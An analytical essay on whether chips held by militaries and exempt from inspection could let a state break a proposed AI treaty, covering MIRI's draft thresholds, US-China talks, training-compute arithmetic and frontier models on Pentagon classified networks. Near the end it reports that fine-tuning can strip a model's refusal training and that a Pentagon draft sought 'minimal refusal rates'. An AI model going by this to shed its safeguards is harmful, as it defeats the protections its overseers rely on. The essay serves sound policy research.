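# Could Military Computing Excluded from Inspection Be Enough to Break an AI Treaty?

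## What a treaty would limit and why military compute might be left out

Some researchers want states to agree on a treaty that would stop, or at least slow, the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. No such treaty exists, but detailed drafts do, and the presidents of the United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks. Enforcing such a treaty would depend largely on counting computer chips and inspecting the buildings that house them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also own these chips, and they are probably the owners least willing to admit foreign inspectors. If a treaty exempted their chips, a state might be able to build a forbidden system using only those chips. Whether it could depends on how many it has, how much computing the system requires, and what counts as breaking the treaty.

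### What there is to count

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model. The program makes predictions on huge quantities of data, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Pre-training comes first and uses general data such as text from the web. Post-training follows, using specialised data or reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever worked. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights and takes far less computation per use than training.

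Nearly all of that work consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Compute means processing capacity in general, and it can be counted as operations performed or as a stock of chips. Stocks are usually measured in H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. A hundred other chips that together match the speed of fifty H100s count as 50 H100-equivalents, or 50 H100e. At peak speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips reach only a share of their peak speed, called their utilisation.

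Chips are the one ingredient of AI that an outsider can count. Data, training methods and finished models are files or ideas, which cost almost nothing to copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their whole proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on this difference. They point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine that the most advanced chip factories need.

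The chips are also conspicuous once they are running. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can photograph. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably find a site of around 10,000 H100e. It is unclear whether they could find one of 1,000, and below 100 the search would probably become quite difficult.

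### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation best known for arguing that superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. The draft treaty they published in November 2025, with full articles and commentary, therefore aims for a long halt, potentially of decades. Its target is artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and his co-authors would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they limit compute as a proxy.

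| Limit in the draft | Where it lies | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The state reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP in a training run | Ban |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100e in one place or on one fast network | The chips go into a declared facility under monitoring |

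Scher and colleagues set the ban low on purpose, to leave a margin in case methods improve and the same compute produces more capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the Strict Threshold, and they estimate that 50 to 100 models were above that threshold by mid-2025. There is a separate limit on post-training because nobody can recall the models already in circulation, but a treaty might still stop people from upgrading them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses that negotiators should revisit, and any conclusion about military compute would change if those numbers did.

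The cluster rule gives inspectors something to enforce. A set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100e counts as a cluster if the chips are in the same place, are joined by links of more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore count. Each state has 120 days to move its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, listing the location, type, number, available serial numbers and interconnections of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Smaller sets may stay where they are, without monitoring, as long as nobody connects them, moves them to evade the rule or uses them for forbidden training.

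Sixteen is a compromise between safety and nuisance. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is not a sum hobbyists spend by accident. By the authors' reckoning they would reach the Monitored Threshold in 7.3 days and the Strict Threshold in two years. (The calculation assumes 50% utilisation and low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 manages about 2 × 10^15 operations per second.)

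### What the draft does with military sites

The draft does not exempt armed forces. Whether a cluster counts depends on how fast its chips are and whether they could train or run AI, regardless of who owns it. The list of examples ends with "every supercomputer", which would include the machines weapons laboratories use to simulate nuclear warheads.

Article VII, on verifying what chips do, makes a concession to secrecy. Its fifth paragraph has the treaty's technical body adjust its methods to how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might get more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security around inspectors. In their commentary, the authors acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but hold that someone must verify that these data centres are not doing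 dangerous AI work. They also worry that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

Another paragraph of the same article requires owners to switch off any chips that monitoring cannot give enough assurance about, and to let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Read literally, this means a defence ministry that refused adequate access would lose the use of its chips, which a great power seems very unlikely to accept.

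The draft treaty contains no military exclusion, but its procedures could easily create one in practice, of unspecified size. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, must agree by consensus before anyone makes a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either country can therefore block an inspection of its own bases. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including those about how to monitor a sensitive site. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely on each country's own intelligence gathering and on whistleblowers, but they admit that gathering intelligence inside a rival's military facilities may not be feasible.

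### Why a state would refuse, and why its rival would object

A general staff would find even the register hard to accept, because rivals would learn from it where the computers are. The treaty authorises members, as a last resort, to attack hardware if they have credible evidence that someone is using it to build superintelligence. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so a French or Indian defence ministry would in effect be declaring its clusters to both.

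Under the draft treaty, inspectors may require declarations of the work each cluster performs and may rerun that work to check the declarations. For any training run above the Monitored Threshold, the technical body's staff get supervised access to all the code and data. Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model to pick out missile launchers in satellite photographs. Opening that run to inspection would show a rival which launchers the agency can see, and how well. The draft forbids inspectors to carry data away, but it can do little about what they remember. The permitted methods also include hardware that would let the executive council disable chips remotely, and few commanders would want an adversary to have a say in whether their computers keep running.

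Defence ministries also have a fair argument for excluding their computers from inspection. Much of what they compute (weather, codes, simulations) isn't AI training, and the draft treaty lets people go on running existing models. But the same chips can often do either job. From outside a facility, an inspector can measure power draw, heat and network traffic, which Scher and colleagues think gives clues but falls short of reasonable assurance.

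Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants without going inside. This suited missiles, which have to leave by truck, but it would be difficult to apply to AI because a trained model can leave on a disk or run inside the building.

Excluded compute is compute that a treaty leaves out of routine inspection for reasons like these. The exclusion may be open-ended, or it may be a capped exclusion, which covers only a stated quantity of chips or operations. In either case, rivals fear breakout, in which a state uses the compute it already has to train a forbidden model before anyone else can respond.

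### Laws that already leave defence out

Negotiators who look to existing AI law for a model will find an open-ended military exclusion. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI statute so far, does not cover AI systems marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)). The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies, and its only real restriction is that a system also used for civilian purposes falls under the Act. It sets no limit on the amount of computing, although the Act does use a compute threshold elsewhere. Under that threshold, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that call for extra duties.

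The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed immediately. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law.

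Neither text is an arms-control agreement, and the EU had little choice about its exemption, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. Still, diplomats tend to borrow wording, and the available wording exempts AI by purpose and sets no ceiling on computation. That fits badly with a treaty that bans computation above a set amount. An exemption by purpose is also hard to check, because only the owner of a closed facility knows what its chips are for.

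### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Agreement between the United States and China matters most because they lead in frontier AI. As of November 2026, they have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents. American officials say there is also an oral understanding about military decisions.

The military strand of US-China talks on AI is the older one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Their September meeting in Washington produced two versions of written commitments, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using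 Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese version sets up an "AI Dialogue". Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to report incidents. Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

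The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

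Bessent was more specific, describing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

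If the Shenzhen understanding became a signed pledge, it would govern what a military AI may decide on its own, but armed forces could keep buying chips and training models as before. The two governments have announced no training threshold, chip count or inspections. They also still compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to advanced processors, and Beijing objected.

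### Two ways to break the treaty

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids developing superintelligence by any means, and Article IV forbids training runs above a compute threshold. A state could violate either article without violating the other, so "breaking the treaty" can mean two things, and the amount of military compute needed is different for each.

A threshold breach is a training run above the legal limit, regardless of what the resulting model can do. An air force that trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on excluded compute would exceed the Strict Threshold threefold and end up with roughly what anyone can already download. Such a breach may still seriously harm the treaty, because other parties will wonder what else the excluded compute is being used for. An inspector can also hope to prove this kind of breach.

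A capability breach occurs when a state gains an ability that the treaty exists to prevent, however few FLOP it used. For MIRI that ability is superintelligence. A negotiator with nearer-term worries might name the automation of AI research or some level of skill in cyberattack. A state might gain such an ability within the legal limits through better training methods, by post-training a strong model it already holds, or even by running such a model on a very large scale. Scher and colleagues accept that limits on training are no longer enough once a model exists that is dangerous merely to use. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to pose that danger, but that judgement has quickly become dated.

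The draft connects the two meanings with a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. This makes sense for enforcement because the accuser doesn't have to prove intent. But it is a poor guide to danger, because it treats developing a copy of DeepSeek-V3 as an attempt to build superintelligence and doesn't cover a state that stays under the limits.

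A few hundred uninspected H100-equivalent chips (H100e) would be enough to exceed a 10^24 FLOP training limit within a few months. The number needed to develop a dangerous capability depends on which model the military starts from and how much compute the capability requires, and nobody has a firm figure for how much that is.

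## How much compute a treaty-breaking model takes

The number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips do the work, how fast they are, how much of that speed they achieve and how long they run:

FLOP = number of H100e × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds

At 40% utilisation, one H100e performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft agreement's ban begins, would therefore need about 290 H100e. Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a run of that size would need about 145,000 H100e over the same period.

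290 H100s fill 37 ordinary eight-chip servers. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen chips, they would cost about $9 million, and 145,000 would cost about $4.5 billion. A defence ministry could hide $9 million in a procurement budget, but it would struggle to hide $4.5 billion.

### How far the answer moves

The 40% figure is a mid-range assumption. Epoch AI, a non-profit that keeps a large public database of AI models, reports in its methods notes, *Estimation*, that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, also assumed 40% when he projected the computing power of leading AI companies.

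Slower memory and slower links between chips reduce utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training by two Chinese companies because they used the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed that is slower in both respects. An army that bought such chips, or spread its chips across poorly connected sites, would need more chips for the same training run.

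The table gives the number of H100e needed for 10^24 FLOP. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, multiply any entry by 500.

| Utilisation | 30 days | 100 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,570 | 770 | 290 |
| 30% | 1,290 | 390 | 140 |
| 40% | 960 | 290 | 110 |
| 50% | 770 | 230 | 86 |

The smaller run would take between about 90 and 2,600 chips, and the larger one between 43,000 and 1.3 million. A state that can wait needs far fewer chips, although it also gives its rivals more time to notice. Commercial developers have a different reason to keep runs short, because better methods and chips arrive while an old run is still going. A simple model of that trade-off by Epoch AI suggests that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of the hardware, but that need not deter a military that only wants to exceed the treaty's limit.

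Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model has to generate many attempts at each task to learn from, and generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text and at 1 to 10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. At 10% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP over 100 days would take about 1,160 H100e instead of 290.

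The number format also affects how many chips a run needs. The 10^15 in the formula is an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit ones. Developers can do some or all of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A run entirely in 8-bit would therefore need only about 145 H100e to reach 10^24 FLOP in the base case, and 72,000 to reach 5 × 10^26. In the draft agreement's own arithmetic, sixteen H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation they would take five years, and the number format explains most of the difference.

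Counts of chip stocks may also depend on the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines H100e as a chip's 8-bit speed relative to the H100's. An actual H100 counts the same in any format, but some other designs may not. A treaty would have to specify the format for counting both operations and chips, since a party could otherwise halve its declared operations or change its declared stock by choosing a convenient format.

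An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds will rarely know their utilisation. To be certain that the site could not have reached 10^24 FLOP, the outsider has to assume perfect utilisation, which no real run achieves. On that assumption, 116 H100e are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 58 with 8-bit arithmetic. A limit meant to exclude any possible breach would therefore have to start from 58 H100e, while an estimate of what a ministry could probably do would start from 290.

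### How large frontier runs have been

As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was Grok 4's, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch estimated that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nearly all such figures are outside estimates, because the companies with the biggest models usually do not publish their own.

Epoch AI prefers to count a model's training operations from its design. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Two of the six operations come from making a prediction and four from working out how to adjust the weights. Epoch AI gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and that total implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The method is accurate, but it requires the developer to disclose the number of weights and the number of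 tokens.

Without them, researchers estimate compute from the hardware using the formula above, often with chip counts and dates from news reports. If the hardware is also unknown, they infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests, by comparing it with models whose compute they know. To check this last method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for several models and tried to recover them from test scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and about five in the worst cases. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. An analyst who relied on it would have accused the developer of using more than four times the draft agreement's limit, when the run had only just reached it.

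| Model | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 | H100e for 100 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | 870 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 6,100 |
| GPT-5 | 6 × 10^25 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 43,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10^26 | 400 | 115,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 145,000 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Those for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from a mid-2026 copy of Epoch AI's database in *Power & grid demand*, a web page about data centres. All the figures are rough. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, which indicate that the true value is probably within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", the least certain of the three.

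Epoch AI has also revised its estimates for individual models. The list's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, apparently based on test scores, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only a sixth of the later estimate. The hardware evidence favours the later one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the low ends of both ranges and 5.7 × 10^26 for the high ends.

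The same check works less neatly for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It based these estimates on public information about the training of Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, and scaled up. That many chip-hours would yield the published 5 × 10^26 FLOP only at about 56% utilisation, which is above the range Epoch AI calls typical. At 40% they would yield 3.5 × 10^26. Perhaps xAI ran its chips unusually well or did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or perhaps the published figure is somewhat high. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the published one, Grok 4 would still have used fifty times the treaty limit.

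Outsiders can only guess at the training compute of the more capable closed models that the leading American companies have released in 2026. Informal public estimates put Mythos, a 2026 model from the American developer Anthropic, at about 1 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, two or three times Grok 4's total. The higher figure assumes that chips drawing 300 megawatts ran for three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which Anthropic could have done but is not known to have done. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the institute had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. The mid-2026 copy of Epoch's database lists no 2026 models from OpenAI, Google or xAI among the largest runs.

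Two other lines of evidence suggest that the largest runs have grown since Grok 4. First, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A year of that growth after Grok 4 would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 720,000 H100e for 100 days. Second, some companies have enough chips for larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 290,000 of them for 100 days. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million. So a run of several times 10^27 FLOP was physically possible in 2026. Whether anyone did one is a guess, and the case of GPT-5 is a good reason not to rely on the trend.

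### What the final run leaves out

All the estimates above cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers use a great deal of compute to try out ideas on small models, test whether the ideas still work at larger sizes, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, according to figures it gave investors. Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. Denain and Wu later found two more cases, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

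| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are approximate. OpenAI's total included projections for the last quarter of the year and relied on Epoch AI's assumption about how the company spread its research costs over time. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without that model the share falls to about 12%. Even so, final runs were the smaller part of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others.

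Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, which is different from FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so a dollar of experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. For counting chips, though, spending is the better guide, because an idle chip still has to be bought and housed. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of the chip-time, then a year-long programme that ended in a single run of Grok 4's size would keep between 175,000 and 410,000 H100e busy throughout the year. (The run itself takes 14.5 million chip-days in the base case. Dividing by 22.6% or 9.6% gives the total for the programme.)

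Companies may be shifting compute further from training runs to other work. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading AI company in 2027 would use about a fifth of its compute for training runs, another fifth to generate training data, and 35% for research experiments. The forecast assumes that AI systems take over much of AI research, so it holds only if something like that happens.

Whether a military would need the same overhead depends on what it wants to build. If an air force wanted only a language model of DeepSeek-V3's size, its engineers could follow published methods and skip nearly all the exploration. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to benefit in this way, since they can read the leaders' papers, train on the output of the leaders' models, or simply know that something is possible. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting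 more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to learn from. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds.

A state trying to build something that nobody has built yet would have no recipe to copy, so OpenAI's overhead is probably the better guide. The state could, however, do much of the exploring before a treaty took effect, or draw on the staff and experience of its own companies. A programme aimed at the frontier would also probably break the draft agreement's limit during its experiments, long before the final run. At $2 an hour for an H100, roughly the market price in Epoch AI's calculations, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million. OpenAI's 2024 spending on everything except final runs would have paid for about 3,200 of them. Breaking the limit that early would give inspectors many more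 chances to catch the programme, if they could get in.

### Why GPT-5 complicates a limit on single runs

For years, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models took about a hundred times more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5's pre-training would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed that pattern. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took only about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, and it did better on many useful tasks.

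Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning, which produced reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and took far less additional compute because post-training had used so little before.

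Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If a model took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods would reach about the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, cutting the cost of the final run to roughly a ninth. Epoch AI stresses that this is a rough estimate from limited data and that the saving varies from test to test.

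OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at that scale needs many specially prepared tasks and trial runs, and each trial takes more compute on a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were doing better at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. Its total research compute probably still rose, since reports at the time projected that its spending would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

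This undermines the idea that the size of a single training run measures how dangerous the resulting model is. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the better model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that size. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough to forbid both models, which is a good argument for setting limits well below the frontier. But whatever methods let GPT-5 beat a model trained with six times as much compute can also improve a model that stays under the lower limit.

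Another difficulty is deciding which training counts as part of a run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only the large pre-training run, because capability had tracked the scale of pre-training and because measuring again after each round of fine-tuning (further training on an existing model) would be impractical. Repeated measurement is still impractical, but the argument about capability is out of date. A regulator who counted only pre-training today would leave out the part of the process that made GPT-5 good. The draft agreement avoids this gap by setting a separate limit on post-training.

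Training data written by another model is harder to account for. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute should include the compute used to train the large model that produced its data, but leaves the question open. A defence ministry could exploit this ambiguity. It could have an existing model write a billion pages of worked solutions, which is inference and so unrestricted under most proposals, and then train a smaller model on those pages in a run below the limit.

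Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute. After that, developers could scale further only by enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. If the prediction is right, a limit on single runs will track capability better than it did in 2025, though developers could still move work outside the run that the limit covers.

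### One exclusion, two answers

By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the limit in the draft agreement, and GPT-5's used about 60 times as much. The amount of compute that can safely be excluded from inspection therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the prohibited training run that negotiators fear.

None of the uncertainties above would put a threshold breach beyond a modest military cluster. Poor utilisation might raise the number of chips needed to one or two thousand, while a longer training run or 8-bit arithmetic might reduce it to under a hundred.

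The numbers for a capability breach are much larger and much less certain. To train a model of GPT-5's size from scratch, a military would need about 18,000 H100e for 100 days, or between 22,000 and 52,000 for a year if it had to run its own experiments in the proportions Denain and Wu found. For a model of Grok 4's size, it would need 145,000 for the training run alone. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have not published the weights or methods of either. There is also no evidence that a copy of either would be superintelligent, so a state seeking superintelligence would presumably need more compute, unless better methods or a head start from an existing model reduced the amount.

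A ministry with 500 uninspected H100e could break the 10^24 limit in about two months. At the same pace, it would need 79 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

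## What changes if the military already holds a frontier model

The 79-year figure applies if the ministry starts from nothing. It may not have to, because American companies already run their best models on the Pentagon's classified networks. A military that has a finished model's weights benefits from all the compute used to train it. The size of that head start depends on whether the military has the weights or only the model's answers, and on how much compute further training takes.

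### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements commit them to deploying their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 networks handle secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be running.

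Anthropic was missing from the list, although the armed forces had been using its Claude models on classified networks for some time. The company had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September.

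A military that can replace one frontier supplier with several others in a few months clearly has access to frontier models, but that does not show that it has the weights.

### Who holds the weights

The official release does not address the subject. The fullest public terms are in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026). *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software, updates the filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. On those terms, military users would send questions and receive answers, and probably could not copy the model. But OpenAI does not explicitly say that it alone holds the weights.

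Anthropic has described a much looser arrangement in a filing to a federal appeals court, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company said that once the Pentagon deploys its technology, it cannot see into it, has no technical ability to control it and has no "kill switch". This suggests that a copy runs somewhere the company cannot reach, but it doesn't show that military engineers can open the file and retrain the model.

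The best evidence of a copy on government hardware comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a nuclear weapons laboratory, which announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. A computer must load a model's weights to run it, so at least one copy was on a government machine, though encryption or contract terms may have kept the laboratory's staff from using it for anything else. Companies run other classified hosting. Oracle, for example, operates ten cloud regions for the US government, some of them cleared for top-secret work (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

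The contracts might show whether the military already has the companies' model weights, but few are public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover prototype deals that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, but the only contract they include for deployment on classified networks is OpenAI's. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he would have liked to know whether the companies had supplied their raw weights.

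A military can get some models without a contract. Any ministry can download DeepSeek-V3, for example. Michael has said he wants open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones, though Reflection, the open-source developer among the eight, had not released a model when the agreements were announced, according to TechSpot. A government determined to break a treaty could also order a company to hand over its weights. An analyst should probably assume that a great power's armed forces can get the weights of a strong model, even though no public document shows that the Pentagon has a closed model it can freely retrain.

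### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Pentagon officials were discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Until then, models in classified settings could read secret documents but were not trained on them.

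Under the Pentagon's plan, engineers would train a copy of a company's model on material such as surveillance reports, in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff with clearance would see it only rarely, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Officials meant to begin with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder describes companies training their own models, whereas Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the Pentagon training the copies. If Engadget is right, military staff would need to be able to change the weights.

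The "military-tuned" models that Vincent wrote about in September are probably not the result of this plan. They run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are cleared only up to Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists features such as projects and reusable playbooks but mentions no retraining, so "tuned" may mean little more than settings and security approval.

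Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic built for national security customers in 2025, is a better precedent. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that these models were better than ordinary Claude models at reading intelligence documents and at certain languages, and that they refused less often to work with classified material. Those are useful changes to an existing model, but none of them gives it a new level of general ability.

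### What further training can add

The simplest thing engineers can do with a model's weights is fine-tune them on a specialised collection of text or images. This teaches the model vocabulary, formats and facts, and it can also undo the model's training to refuse certain requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract leaves it out.

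Reinforcement learning improves the model further by training it on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, the program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. After many rounds, the model gets better at working through long problems, catching its own mistakes and using software tools.

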